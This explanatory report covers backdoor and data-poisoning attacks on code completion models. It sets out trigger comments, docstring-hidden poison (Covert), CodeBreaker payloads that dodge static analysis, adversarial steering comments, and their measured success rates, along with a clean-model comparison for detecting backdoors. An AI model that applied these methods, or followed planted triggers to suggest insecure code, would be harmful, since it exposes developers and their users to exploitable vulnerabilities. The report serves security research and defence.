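# Comments, docstrings, imports and file metadata as backdoor triggers in code completion models

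## What a code completion model reads and how a trigger works

A code completion model is a language model that suggests the next tokens, line or function from the code around a programmer's cursor. In an editor such as Visual Studio Code, the suggestion appears as dimmed text, and the programmer accepts it with the Tab key or keeps typing. Companies train these models on very large collections of source code, much of it from public repositories. Anyone can publish a repository, so an attacker can use one to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. Many authors call a backdoor a "Trojan". The insecure code that the attacker wants the model to suggest is called the payload or, in some papers, the bait.

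*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated such attacks on two completion systems. Later groups have tried many kinds of trigger, many of which programmers write anyway, such as comments, docstrings (the descriptive text at the head of a Python function), import statements and copyright lines. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned models under their own control. A trigger can work only if its text reaches the model, which depends on how the editor assembles the request.

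### How an editor builds the prompt

The prompt is the text the model receives for one suggestion. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Common words tend to become single tokens, and rarer words tend to become several. For example, the tokenizer of the language model GPT-2 splits `yaml` into `y` and `aml` (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023, *TrojanPuzzle*). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the suggestion is complete.

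Early systems worked from left to right and used only the code before the cursor. But programmers spend much of their time changing the middle of existing files, and *Green AI* (2026) treats fill-in-the-middle prediction, which also gives the model the code after the cursor, as a closer match to work in a modern editor. In the example prompt format in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), one marker introduces the code before the cursor (the prefix), another introduces the code after it (the suffix), and a last one stands for the missing middle. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of completion models that the toolmaker JetBrains built for its own editors. Mellum puts the suffix first, so that the code just before the cursor comes directly before the text the model has to produce.

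A trigger can work only if it is in a part of the file that the model receives. Schuster and colleagues took their identifying text only from the tops of files because the models of the time could not use text after the cursor. Fill-in-the-middle models can, so a line near the bottom of a file may reach them too.

The prompt has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. Mellum's window holds 8,192 tokens. Some open code models accept up to 128,000, but a completion tool has to respond quickly (JetBrains aimed to answer 90% of requests within half a second), and long prompts take longer to process. Text outside the window cannot act as a trigger. A licence notice on line 1 is therefore probably a weaker trigger in a file of several thousand lines than in a short one, unless the editor keeps the top of the file in the prompt.

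Part of the window holds cross-file context, which *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) defines as information in other files that the current file depends on. In practice, editors draw on more than these dependencies. GitHub (2023) described a technique called neighboring tabs, which let Copilot use every file open in the editor. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions now lists the code around the cursor, snippets from open tabs and the history of recent edits among the inputs.

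JetBrains goes further and searches the project. One of its retrieval methods collects files in order of their distance in the folder tree, cuts them into overlapping chunks of lines, and scores each chunk against the code at the cursor:

$$\text{IoU}(x,y)=\frac{|C_x\cap C_y|}{|C_x\cup C_y|}$$

Here $C_x$ and $C_y$ are the sets of tokens in the two pieces of code, so the score is the fraction of their distinct tokens that appear in both. The highest-scoring chunks go into the prompt, and the candidates also include files the developer recently touched. A licence header shares few tokens with working code, so this scoring would tend to exclude the headers of other files. A helper function with a comment inside it is more likely to be included.

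Next edit suggestions, a feature that dates from 2025, draw on the widest range of context and propose changes at the cursor, elsewhere in the file or in another file. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code and of the Zed editor. They found six components in the context: recently viewed code, edit history, the syntax surrounding the cursor, definitions from other files, an outline of the current file, and the editor's error messages. The edit history includes text that the developer removed with undo. The Zed prompt they reproduce has a file path above the recently viewed code, so the path could also serve as a trigger.

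### Syntax trees and raw text

*Pythia* (2019) introduced a completion system that reads abstract syntax trees instead of text. A parser turns the program into a hierarchy of elements such as modules, calls and variables, which the model receives in order. The parser discards comments, so Schuster and colleagues ruled out comment lines as identifying text when they attacked Pythia, but allowed them against their other system, which they based on GPT-2 and which reads raw text. Pythia also predicted only attributes of objects, such as method names, so it could not learn one of the study's three payloads, a dangerously low iteration count for password-based encryption.

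Current code completion tools read raw text. Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* recommends steering the suggestions with descriptive comments and with the imports that the programmer means to use. The tools that Lyu and colleagues studied still use syntax trees to choose which code to copy into the prompt, but they copy it as source text, which can include comments. A comment can work as guidance or as a trigger because the model's prediction depends on it.

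### How training ties a payload to a trigger

A programmer who encrypts data with the AES cipher has to choose a mode of operation. ECB mode encrypts each block of data separately, so equal blocks of plaintext give equal blocks of ciphertext and patterns in the data remain visible. CBC mode avoids this. *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a backdoor with the comment "Encrypt the key". In the poisoned file, the code after that comment selects ECB, where the original file selected CBC.

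During training the model predicts each token of each file from the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

$$L=-\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next. On a poisoned file the loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to ECB after the comment and the cipher call. On an ordinary file it falls when the model gives a higher probability to CBC after the cipher call alone. These two pressures conflict unless the prediction depends on whether the comment is there. Modern models can represent that dependence easily, because their attention layers weigh earlier tokens by relevance, including tokens many lines back.

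The model may learn to favour ECB everywhere, rather than only under the condition the attacker intended. Schuster and colleagues guarded against this by including files in which the identifying text precedes the insecure mode, along with versions of the same files that omit the text and use the secure mode.

The contrast worked well in the researchers' case studies. For one repository, the GPT-2 system gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8% before the attack, and gave ECB 100.0% afterward. In files from other repositories, the average probability of ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, though the researchers had only four such files to check. Results were less complete in their larger study, where one attack on a single repository made ECB the top suggestion in 73% of cases, up from 0%.

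Schuster and colleagues use "trigger" for the line where the programmer makes the choice, and "targeting feature" for the text that identifies the victim. Most later papers use "trigger" for the text that activates the payload. Hussain and colleagues count the comment and the cipher call together as one two-part trigger.

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

The figures above come from model poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model directly on specially made files. To do this, the attacker must control part of the model's supply chain, such as an editor plugin or the training server. Schuster and colleagues point out that a model's weights, unlike source code, typically have no change history to review.

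In data poisoning, the attacker only publishes files and relies on someone else to collect them. This is the weaker position, and Schuster and colleagues raised the number of files from 800 of each kind to 3,000 for their targeted data-poisoning attacks on GPT-2. However, far more people can attempt data poisoning. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company trained its custom completion model on a curated corpus from nearly 10 million public and internal repositories, and no team could read that much code by hand.

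In most later experiments, researchers take a clean pre-trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, with a few poisoned files mixed in. Aghakhani and colleagues put 160 poisoned files into a set of 80,000, or 0.2%. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, used the same proportion. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, generated only 20 poisoned files for most of the attacks they studied, alongside 80,000 clean ones. These fine-tuning proportions are of little use for estimating how many files an attacker would need to influence a model in its first, much larger round of training.

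All three groups worked with CodeGen, a family of left-to-right models from Salesforce, and trained it with a window of 2,048 tokens. Much of the evidence on triggers therefore comes from models that read shorter prompts than today's editors send and read nothing below the cursor.

### Who puts the trigger into the prompt

In the standard backdoor attack, the attacker supplies the trigger. For example, someone who has tampered with an image classifier can show it a picture with a small mark in the corner. Attackers can rarely do this with code completion, because the prompt comes from the victim's own editor and files. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) notes that users of a code model will not add the trigger themselves. The trigger must either occur naturally in developers' files or get there by some other route.

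An attacker can choose whom a backdoor affects by using a trigger that already occurs in those people's code. A company's licence line reaches the people who edit files containing it, and a popular import reaches a large part of a programming community. An attacker with read access to the target's code can find such text, and Rubel and colleagues consider an educated guess, such as the company's name, a workable substitute. However, the attacker can't change the text or control where it occurs, so it may also appear in the files of people who were never the target.

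An inserted trigger can be a string that hardly anyone would write by chance, but someone must place it in the files. Rubel and colleagues consider an outside contributor to an open-source project who adds the trigger while making small maintenance edits. The project's reviewers would closely examine insecure code from a stranger, but they may be less careful if a trusted colleague later accepts such code as a suggestion from the model.

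A trigger could also reach the model through context that the editor gathers on its own. Lyu and colleagues recount an incident in which a developer briefly opened a configuration file containing a secret key, and the tool later suggested the key in plain text elsewhere in the code, even after the developer had put the file on an exclusion list. Their study concerns secrets and insecure patterns that pass from context into suggestions, with no backdoor in the model, but a trigger in an opened file could enter the context the same way.

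Experiments differ in whether researchers add the trigger to the test prompts, which affects how to interpret their success rates. Yan and colleagues added it at the beginning of the function in each prompt, so their rates measure how the model behaves when the trigger is present, not how often a real developer's file would contain it. Aghakhani and colleagues cut real files off just before the security-relevant call and used the preceding text unchanged, so their rates reflect text that programmers had written for their own reasons.

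### Measuring success and accidental firing

Yan and colleagues took 40 files that the model had not seen in training and made two prompts from each: a clean prompt, and a triggered prompt that differed only by the added trigger. They drew ten suggestions per prompt and looked for the payload. With $n$ prompts and $k$ suggestions each, let $x_{ij}=1$ if suggestion $j$ for triggered prompt $i$ contains the payload, and 0 otherwise. Two attack success rates follow:

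$$\text{ASR}_{\text{suggestions}}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}x_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{prompts}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le j\le k}x_{ij}$$

The left-hand rate is the share of all sampled suggestions that are insecure. The right-hand rate is the share of prompts with at least one insecure suggestion among their $k$ suggestions, where $k$ is usually ten. The false trigger rate has the same two forms, but uses clean prompts instead of triggered ones. The two forms are equal when $k=1$ but can differ widely when $k$ is larger, as an invented example with four prompts and ten suggestions per prompt shows.

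| Pattern | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Share of suggestions | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 25% | 25% |
| Scattered | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 100% |

The concentrated attack has a higher success rate per suggestion, but the scattered attack's success rate per prompt is four times as high. If the scattered row came from clean prompts, the false trigger rate would be 10% per suggestion or 100% per prompt.

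Real results lie between these patterns. With a comment as the trigger, one version of Yan and colleagues' attack produced the payload in 178 of 400 suggestions (44.5%), and at least once for 25 of 40 prompts (62.5%), after the first pass through the training data. If each suggestion had an independent 44.5% chance of containing the payload, about 99.7% of the prompts would have produced it at least once. The successes were evidently concentrated in the 25 affected prompts, which produced the payload in about 70% of their suggestions, while the other 15 never produced it. On clean prompts, the same model produced the payload in 2 of 400 suggestions, both for a single prompt.

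A programmer who looks only at the first dimmed suggestion faces roughly the per-suggestion rate, while one who looks through the alternatives faces a risk closer to the per-prompt rate. The per-prompt rate can only grow as more suggestions are drawn. Aghakhani and colleagues found that a plain attack, with the insecure code openly present in the training files, succeeded for 41.88% of prompts at ten suggestions and 56.88% at fifty.

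Two features of these experiments raise the reported rates. Both groups sampled at three temperatures (a setting that controls how varied the suggestions are) and reported the highest rate. Some models also suggest the payload without any poisoning. Before the attack, Aghakhani and colleagues' base model produced one of the four payloads, an unsafe way of sending files to a web user, within ten suggestions for 12.5% of the prompts. A false trigger rate therefore means little without the same rate for an unpoisoned model.

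Comparing kinds of trigger requires measuring accidental firing, reliability and visibility. Accidental firing combines the false trigger rate with how often the trigger text appears in files the attacker did not target. The formulas count a suggestion in such a file as a success, even though a targeted attack was not meant to reach it. Reliability is how well the attack success rate holds up when the wording or the rest of the prompt changes, when the model is larger, or when someone trains it further. Visibility is how easily a person or an automated filter notices the trigger. It has to be judged both in the training files, where the trigger appears near the payload or a disguised form of it, and in the developer's own file, where the trigger appears without it.

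## Comment phrases

The simplest trigger to design is a comment that the attacker makes up. Python ignores everything after the `#`, so the attacker can word the comment freely without changing how the program runs. The comment can also read as a description of the code beneath it, so that it looks natural next to a security-relevant call. However, whoever trains the model can remove the trigger by deleting comments, also without affecting the program.

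An invented phrase is also easy for a model to learn. Suppose $n_p$ poisoned files contain the phrase followed by the payload, and $n_o$ ordinary files contain the same phrase followed by secure code. The share of the training data that supports the payload after the phrase is

$$\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_o}$$

If nobody else has written the phrase, $n_o$ is zero and the share is 1, even with few poisoned files. Rubel and colleagues got poor results in preliminary tests with very common comments, such as licence texts, and they suspect that pre-trained models have learned to ignore such text.

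### The three CodeBreaker comments

In their CodeBreaker attack, Yan and colleagues studied three coding tasks in detail and wrote a separate trigger comment for each. In the first task, a program fills in a web page template using Flask, a Python web framework. The trigger is "# Process the proper template by calling the secure method", and the payload is a call that skips the automatic escaping of user input, which can let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. A model that simply did what the comment describes would write secure code. The 44.5% success rate in the earlier worked example comes from this task, where the comment also fired by accident less often than import triggers did.

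The researchers built the poisoned files from 20 files that use the secure call. They kept each original unchanged and made seven altered copies of it. Each copy has the insecure code in place of the secure call and the comment at the start of the relevant function, as in the test prompts.

The second task fetches data from a web address. Its comment describes sending a request "with the verification setting", and the payload turns off the server certificate check, so an impostor could intercept the connection. The third task sets up a network server. Its comment is "# Bind the server to interface", and the payload makes the server accept connections on every network interface, including any that face the internet.

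The table gives the number of insecure suggestions out of 400 for the version of the attack that disguises the payload from static analysis tools, which scan code for insecure patterns without running it.

| Task | Passes through the training data | With the comment | Without the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate check | 1 | 178 (44.5%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Certificate check | 2 | 103 (25.8%) | 1 (0.3%) |
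| Certificate check | 3 | 137 (34.3%) | 0 |
| Network server | 1 | 176 (44.0%) | 129 (32.3%) |
| Network server | 2 | 140 (35.0%) | 95 (23.8%) |
| Network server | 3 | 211 (52.8%) | 54 (13.5%) |

After one pass, the two attacks had almost the same success rate, but only the first behaved like a backdoor. In the server task, the comment added about 12 percentage points to a rate that was already high without it. With the payload in plain form, the comment made no useful difference after one pass. The model produced the payload 157 times with the comment and 165 times without it. It had learned to write the insecure code before it learned to make that depend on the comment. After three passes, it produced the payload 231 times with the comment and 78 times without it.

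Yan and colleagues suggest that the server payload is harder to confine to its trigger comment because it changes a value inside an existing call, while the other payloads add a function or a parameter. A shortage of ordinary examples probably doesn't fully explain the difference. By the researchers' file counts, the 80,000 training files would have included about 75 with the server call and about 100 with the template call, yet the template payload hardly ever appeared without its comment.

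The near-zero rate in the certificate task probably makes the comment look more precise than it is, because the disguised payload is unusual. After one pass, the model produced the plain payload without the comment 30 times in 400, compared with once for the disguised payload. Of the 4,124 files in the researchers' pool of ordinary training code that use the download function, 471 (11%) already turn off the certificate check. A model can therefore learn the plain payload from ordinary code, but hardly anyone writes the disguised form by chance.

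### Who would type the comment?

A developer might well write a comment about binding a server, but is very unlikely to write the template sentence word for word. The success rates, measured with the comment already in place, do not reflect how rarely that would happen. If a fraction $q$ of real prompts contains the comment, the overall rate of insecure suggestions is

$$r = q\,s + (1-q)\,f$$

where $s$ is the attack success rate and $f$ is the false trigger rate, both per suggestion. Suppose, generously, that one prompt in 10,000 contains the comment. With the third-pass figures, the certificate attack would then yield about one insecure suggestion in 29,000. The server attack would still yield 13.5%, almost all of it in files without the comment. For a phrase that nobody types, the false trigger rate is practically the whole risk, and the attack that looks worse as a backdoor does more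 damage.

The experiments show that a few poisoned files can tie a payload to one sentence, but not that the sentence would reach a model in normal use. Yan and colleagues later repeated their template attack with a revised method from Aghakhani and colleagues, which adds no phrase to the poisoned files. The trigger is instead any function that answers a web request by filling in a template. On average, about 39% of prompts produced the payload at least once in fifty suggestions. This attack targets anyone who writes such a function, so the attacker can't use a specific phrase to choose victims.

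Alternatively, the attacker could put the comment into the victim's files. An attacker with that much access might want more than a single fixed payload.

### A comment that selects later tokens

Rubel and colleagues designed an attack they call prompt-indexing. A comment contains numbers that give the positions of words further down the file, and the model learns to copy the words at those positions. The attacker can therefore choose the payload after training has finished.

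In one illustration, a comment appears to name the file's author, with two numbers attached to the name. The next line is a comment of a few ordinary words. The first number selects the end of the word `yaml`, the name of a Python library for reading configuration files, to mark where the model should act. The second selects the word `load`. When the developer types `yaml.`, the model suggests `load` instead of the safer `safe_load`. Used carelessly, `load` can run code hidden in a configuration file.

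The experiments used a more artificial setup than the author comment. Each poisoned file had a line with the word "trigger" and two numbers, which selected two tokens from a line of random tokens below it. A function further down contained the first selected token, a dot and the second. In the tests, the model had to supply the second token. With 2% of the training files poisoned, the smallest model did so in at most 23.4% of its suggestions, even with only three to five tokens to choose from. The researchers then raised the share to 10%, using 350 altered copies of each of 120 files, or 42,000 poisoned files.

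The table compares the results at 10% with a baseline calculated for this report, which is the success rate of a model that has learned to copy a token from the line but picks one at random.

| Tokens in the line | Random pick | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 26% | 47% | 93% | 87% |
| 6 to 10 | 13% | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 to 15 | 8% | 7% | 9% | 9% |

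With short lines, the two larger models used the numbers. With lines of 10 to 15 tokens, all three models did about as well as random picking, and so did the smallest model in the 2% trial. The models had apparently learned to copy from the line but could not reliably count positions in it. None of them produced the selected token when the trigger was absent.

Rubel and colleagues see no practical use for the attack on models of this size, because five tokens give too little choice to build arbitrary payloads. They expect it could become relevant with bigger models. Their results offer only weak support for this, since the 2-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the 6-billion-parameter one at every length, though both are small by current standards. The attack also needs write access to the victim's repository and a far larger share of the training data than the 0.2% in the CodeBreaker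 experiments.

### Comments that steer an unpoisoned model

An attacker who can add text to the prompt may not need to poison anything. Code models learn from files in which comments describe the code that follows, so a comment that describes insecure code makes the model more likely to generate it.

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler et al., 2024) presents INSEC, an attack built on this principle. INSEC inserts the same comment above the line the developer is typing in every request. To find the comment, a program randomly swaps tokens in a pool of candidates and keeps those that most often make the completion service write insecure code on a set of practice tasks. The program only needs to send requests and read the answers, so it works on commercial services whose internals are secret. The comment need not be readable, because the developer never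 sees it. The researchers demonstrated this with an editor plug-in that secretly alters the GitHub Copilot extension, but they did not release it to real users.

Their tests covered 16 types of security weakness in five programming languages, with 12 tasks for each type. They divided the tasks equally among the search, the tuning of the method and the final test, so the final results come from tasks the search had not used. For each task they drew 100 completions and checked them with CodeQL, a static analysis tool that was 98% accurate in a manual check. The comments raised the share of insecure completions by about 50 percentage points across several open models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot. For most of these systems, the completed code still worked nearly as often as before. Developing an attack on the OpenAI model cost less than $10.

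Even a readable comment can have an effect this large. In *A Simple Adversarial Attack against Code Completion Engines*, Zhao and Geng (2025) present ABCC, a method in which a language model writes a piece of vulnerable code and then a comment to match it. In one example, the comment describes copying a text message but gives the size of the pointer to the message instead of the message's length. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct used the correct length without the comment but wrote the bug when the comment was present.

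Across tasks covering 12 types of weakness, 18% of the completions were vulnerable without the comment and 68% with it. This is a rise of 50 percentage points, or a relative increase of 277.7%, which the paper mislabels as absolute. The figures are less reliable than those for INSEC because the evaluation relied largely on language models to judge the code. In a second example, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct found no obvious flaw in the completion written with the comment or the one written without it, while GPT-4 listed possible vulnerabilities in both.

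More recent models follow such comments too. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on 700 small Flask programs they wrote. Each program had an unfinished function and a comment that stated an insecure task in plain words, usually as a to-do note. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on 700 ordinary Python tasks.

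The gap between those ranges overstates the effect of the comments. In the Flask programs, input from a web user was already heading for a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks gave little opportunity for a vulnerability. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and say a fair test would change only the comment. Their prompt also told the models to complete the parts marked by the comments, so the models were responding to a direct request as well as to the file. The high rate does not depend solely on the detector that looks for known insecure patterns. Without it, eight of the models still had rates of about 62% to 79%, and the other two about 46% to 54%.

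In a smaller test with two of the models and 30 programs, moving the comment to the top or bottom of the file made little difference. The four models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) averaged 86.5%, compared with 84.5% for the six that had it, so the tendency to act on comments seems to come from the original training on code. The study leaves out closed commercial models, and the commercial systems in the other two studies are several years old, so it is still unknown how well the strongest current models resist such comments.

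These results leave a narrow role for a trained-in comment trigger. An attacker with a malicious plug-in can immediately use a steering comment on an unpoisoned model for a few dollars. In a shared repository, though, other people will read the comment and may notice a plain description of insecure code. A trained-in trigger can be a harmless sentence, or even one that mentions security, because its effect does not depend on its meaning.

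### Telling a backdoor from a followed instruction

A single insecure completion after a comment can have several explanations. The model may often write that insecure code anyway, or it may be following the comment's meaning. Poisoning may also have made the payload more common everywhere, as in the server task. The model has a backdoor only if poisoning trained it to associate the payload with the comment.

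Comparing the same poisoned model with and without the comment rules out a generally high rate, but it does not rule out ordinary instruction-following. For that, the same comment has to go to a clean model, ideally one with the same starting point and the same further training, minus the poisoned files. If $P$ stands for the poisoned model, $C$ for the clean model, and 1 and 0 for prompts with and without the comment, the effect of the backdoor is

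$$B=(p_{P,1}-p_{P,0})-(p_{C,1}-p_{C,0})$$

where each $p$ is a share of insecure suggestions. Rubel and colleagues measured all four shares in an attack that used a licence notice as the trigger, with 2% of the training files poisoned. The payload was a Flask function that can expose files outside the intended folder. The table sets their results beside some of those above. A dash marks a combination that the results do not cover.

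| Experiment | Clean model, no comment | Clean model, comment | Poisoned model, no comment | Poisoned model, comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubel and colleagues, licence notice | 5% | 3% | 5% | 66% |
| Yan and colleagues, certificate check, one pass | – | – | 0.3% | 44.5% |
| Yan and colleagues, network server, one pass | – | – | 32.3% | 44.0% |
| Zhao and Geng | 18% | 68% | – | – |

In Rubel and colleagues' results, $B$ is $(66-5)-(3-5)=63$ percentage points, so the notice by itself explains none of the effect. In Zhao and Geng's experiment, a comment raised the insecure share by 50 points without a backdoor. That is slightly more than the 44-point rise in the certificate task, so the cause of a rise cannot be determined from its size.

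The missing control is a real concern for the plain payload in CodeBreaker's certificate task, because the comment mentions the verification setting and could prompt even a clean model to write that setting and sometimes switch it off. The concern is minor for the disguised payload, which a clean model would have little reason to write.

A developer who suspects a downloaded model can run the same check if its publisher names the model it was derived from. The developer sends both models the same prompts, with and without the comment, and compares the four rates. A hosted completion service usually has no clean counterpart to test, so a developer using one may be able to tell that a suggestion is unsafe but not why the model made it.

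## Docstrings as triggers and as hiding places for poisoned examples

A Python docstring is a piece of quoted text that stands as the first statement of a function, class or file and describes it:

```python
def show_profile(name):
    """Return the profile page for one user."""
```

Unlike comments, docstrings stay available while the program runs, so tools such as the built-in `help` function can display them. As with comments, their wording normally has no effect on what the function computes.

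Docstrings have two roles in research on backdoors. A docstring in the developer's file can be the trigger, with its wording activating the backdoor. A docstring can also hide a poisoned example in a training file, in which case the developer's file doesn't need a docstring for the backdoor to work.

How to clean the training data depends on whether the docstring is the trigger or the hiding place. If the docstring is the trigger and the payload is ordinary code below it, static analysis can find the payload. Deleting all docstrings would remove the trigger but leave the insecure code, which the model might then learn to suggest even without the trigger. If the whole example is inside a docstring, static analysis tools generally skip it, but deleting docstrings removes all of it. Most of the evidence concerns docstrings as hiding places.

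### The Covert attack

Aghakhani and colleagues call their method of hiding poisoned examples in docstrings Covert. They released a first version of the paper in 2023 and presented the final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024. In the first version, the attack puts the body of the relevant function in a docstring, while in the final version it puts the whole file in one.

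A model can learn to suggest the payload in live code even though the poisoned files contain it only as quoted text, because the training loss counts every token whether or not Python would run it. The attacker has to put the surrounding code in the docstring too. Aghakhani and colleagues explain that if the attacker hid only the payload, the model would learn to suggest it inside docstrings.

With the surrounding code included, the text before the payload is the same kind as in a working program. The main remaining difference is the opening quotation marks. In a whole-file docstring, these may be hundreds of lines above the payload, and if the file is longer than the 2,048-token training window, they may fall outside the window.

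The 2024 experiment, with 160 poisoned files among 80,000, used a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters. It tested four types of vulnerability with 40 unseen prompts each, and the programming task itself was the trigger. With the poison in docstrings, at least one of ten suggestions was insecure for 41.25% of prompts, compared with 41.88% for the plain attack, which put the poison in ordinary code. That is a difference of one prompt in 160, so on average hiding the examples in docstrings barely reduced the attack's success.

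The 2023 experiments are more detailed because they used a trigger comment and tested prompts with and without it. For each of three payloads, the researchers built the poisoned files the way Yan and colleagues later did for CodeBreaker. For Covert, they put the secure and insecure versions of the function in docstrings. The table shows how many of 400 suggestions were insecure after three passes through the training data, at the middle of three temperature settings.

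| Payload | Ordinary uses found in 18,310 repositories | Poison in code: with comment / without | Poison in docstrings: with comment / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe file sending | 504 | 123 / 71 | 90 / 34 |
| Unsafe YAML loading | 87 | 72 / 0 | 44 / 3 |
| Unescaped web template | 7 | 67 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

For file sending, the docstring version produced the payload less often than the code version, but the comment had about the same effect on both. It added 56 insecure suggestions when the poison was in docstrings and 52 when it was in code.

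In the YAML test, the model learned to produce the payload before it learned the condition for producing it. After two passes, the docstring version produced the payload 71 times with the comment and 87 times without it. An unpoisoned model never produced it for these prompts. The comment made a clear difference only after the third pass.

The template payload failed completely in docstrings at this setting. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to the payload's rarity, since they expect CodeGen's pre-training code to contain few examples of it too. If they are right, poison in a docstring works mainly by making familiar insecure code more likely in a certain context, and is much worse at teaching the model code it has hardly seen.

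Adding clean data to double the training set to 160,000 files, while keeping the same 160 poisoned ones, did not weaken Covert. It produced the file-sending payload 124 times, up from 90, and still never produced the template payload.

### Why a replication found a weaker attack

Yan and colleagues replicated the 2023 version of Covert to compare it with their own CodeBreaker attack. With a trigger comment and the template payload, Covert produced 25 to 32 insecure suggestions out of 400 (6.25% to 8%), depending on the number of training passes. The same payload in ordinary code produced 154 to 162 (38.5% to 40.5%). This gap looks very different from the one between 41.25% and 41.88%.

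Part of the difference arises because the 2024 percentages are per prompt, while Yan and colleagues' totals are per suggestion. Per prompt, their Covert attack succeeded for 7 to 11 of 40 prompts (17.5% to 27.5%), compared with 21 or 22 (about 54%) for poison in code. Covert is still clearly weaker, but by a factor of two to three instead of about five.

The choice of payload explains more, because Yan and colleagues' main case study covers only the template payload, the hardest one for Covert, while the 2024 percentages average four vulnerabilities. An average of 41.25% could include a complete failure on one vulnerability if the attack succeeded for 55% of prompts on each of the other three.

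Seen this way, the replication was more successful than the original. At the best of the three temperatures, Aghakhani and colleagues' 2023 attack produced the template payload 0 times out of 400 after one pass, 8 times after two and 2 times after three. Yan and colleagues trained on a different collection of repositories, which may explain the improvement.

They also tested Covert on the certificate and network server payloads from the comment experiments. The table shows their results, averaged over the three passes, when the prompt contained the trigger comment.

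| Payload | Files with the payload in a pool of 432,243 ordinary files | Poison in code | Poison in docstrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unescaped web template | 10 | 39.2% | 7.2% |
| Disabled certificate check | 471 | 39.2% | 33.5% |
| Server open on all interfaces | 24 | 43.5% | 34.8% |

For the other two payloads, poison in docstrings achieved at least 80% of the success rate of poison in code. However, the server figure overstates how well the backdoor worked, because after one pass the model produced that payload 119 times with the comment and 160 times without it.

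The server result also suggests that rarity may not be the whole explanation. That payload appeared in only 24 ordinary files, not many more than the template payload's 10, yet Covert worked far better with it. A likely reason is that the server attack only has to change an address inside a call the model would write anyway, while the template attack has to replace a single call with code that opens a file, reads it and passes the contents to another library.

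The choice of trigger also affects the results. When Yan and colleagues replaced the comment trigger with an unrelated import statement, Covert produced the same template payload 72, 112 and 118 times after one, two and three passes, while the results for poison placed in code changed little. The payload's rarity therefore can't fully explain the weak result with the comment trigger.

Yan and colleagues later tried the 2024 version of Covert on the template payload and reported that it worked well. Besides changing the comment, that version had dropped the secure examples and made 16 copies of each of 10 insecure files. The new test also drew up to fifty suggestions per prompt instead of ten, so its success rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

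Together, the two studies show that a model can learn an insecure suggestion from quoted text and reproduce it in live code. In their experiments, poison in docstrings worked as well as poison in code for some payloads but much worse for at least one.

A plain text search can still find a payload hidden in a docstring. Aghakhani and colleagues address this weakness with a second attack that leaves part of the payload out of the training files. Yan and colleagues point out that a static analysis tool can also catch the payload when the model suggests it, because by then it is ordinary code.

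### The wording of a function docstring as a trigger

Very little published work tests whether the wording of a function's docstring can trigger a backdoor in a completion model. Aghakhani and colleagues ran one related test using an author's name in text at the top of the file, but a string like that identifies a person or project and doesn't describe what a function does.

Recent research on other code models has mostly put triggers in the program code itself. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) uses five families of trigger: two kinds of statement that never run, assertions that are always true, renamed identifiers, and constants rewritten as longer expressions. Removing comments and docstrings does not remove these triggers.

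A function docstring would have one advantage as a trigger: it comes directly before the function's body, so even a model that reads only the code above the cursor would normally receive it. The disadvantage is that docstrings vary between developers, unlike licence notices, which people copy without changes. One developer might describe the function at the start of this section as "Return the profile page for one user", another as "Show a user's profile", and a third might write nothing.

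The formula for a rarely typed comment also applies to docstrings. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of the functions for a common task have a docstring with exactly the attacker's wording, and that the model suggests the payload for half of those functions. If it suggests the payload 1% of the time for other wordings, the overall rate is about 2%. If the model also responds to paraphrases and the rate for other wordings rises to 40%, the overall rate is about 40%. The docstring's wording would then hardly matter, because the trigger would be the task itself, as in the 2024 Covert experiment, and the attacker could no longer use the wording to choose victims.

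A few function docstrings are the same everywhere because a tool generates them. For example, the web framework Django gives each new project a script containing a function with the docstring "Run administrative tasks." Such a docstring would appear often enough for a trigger, but like any common comment, it would also appear with harmless code in many ordinary training files.

A docstring's format may be more useful to an attacker than its wording. Aghakhani and colleagues mention "special docstring formatting", along with copyright notices, as something an attacker could find in a target's public code. An organisation might use the same unusual headings for arguments and return values in every function, whatever the function does. The researchers only suggested using such formatting, and their 2023 experiments used an invented comment instead.

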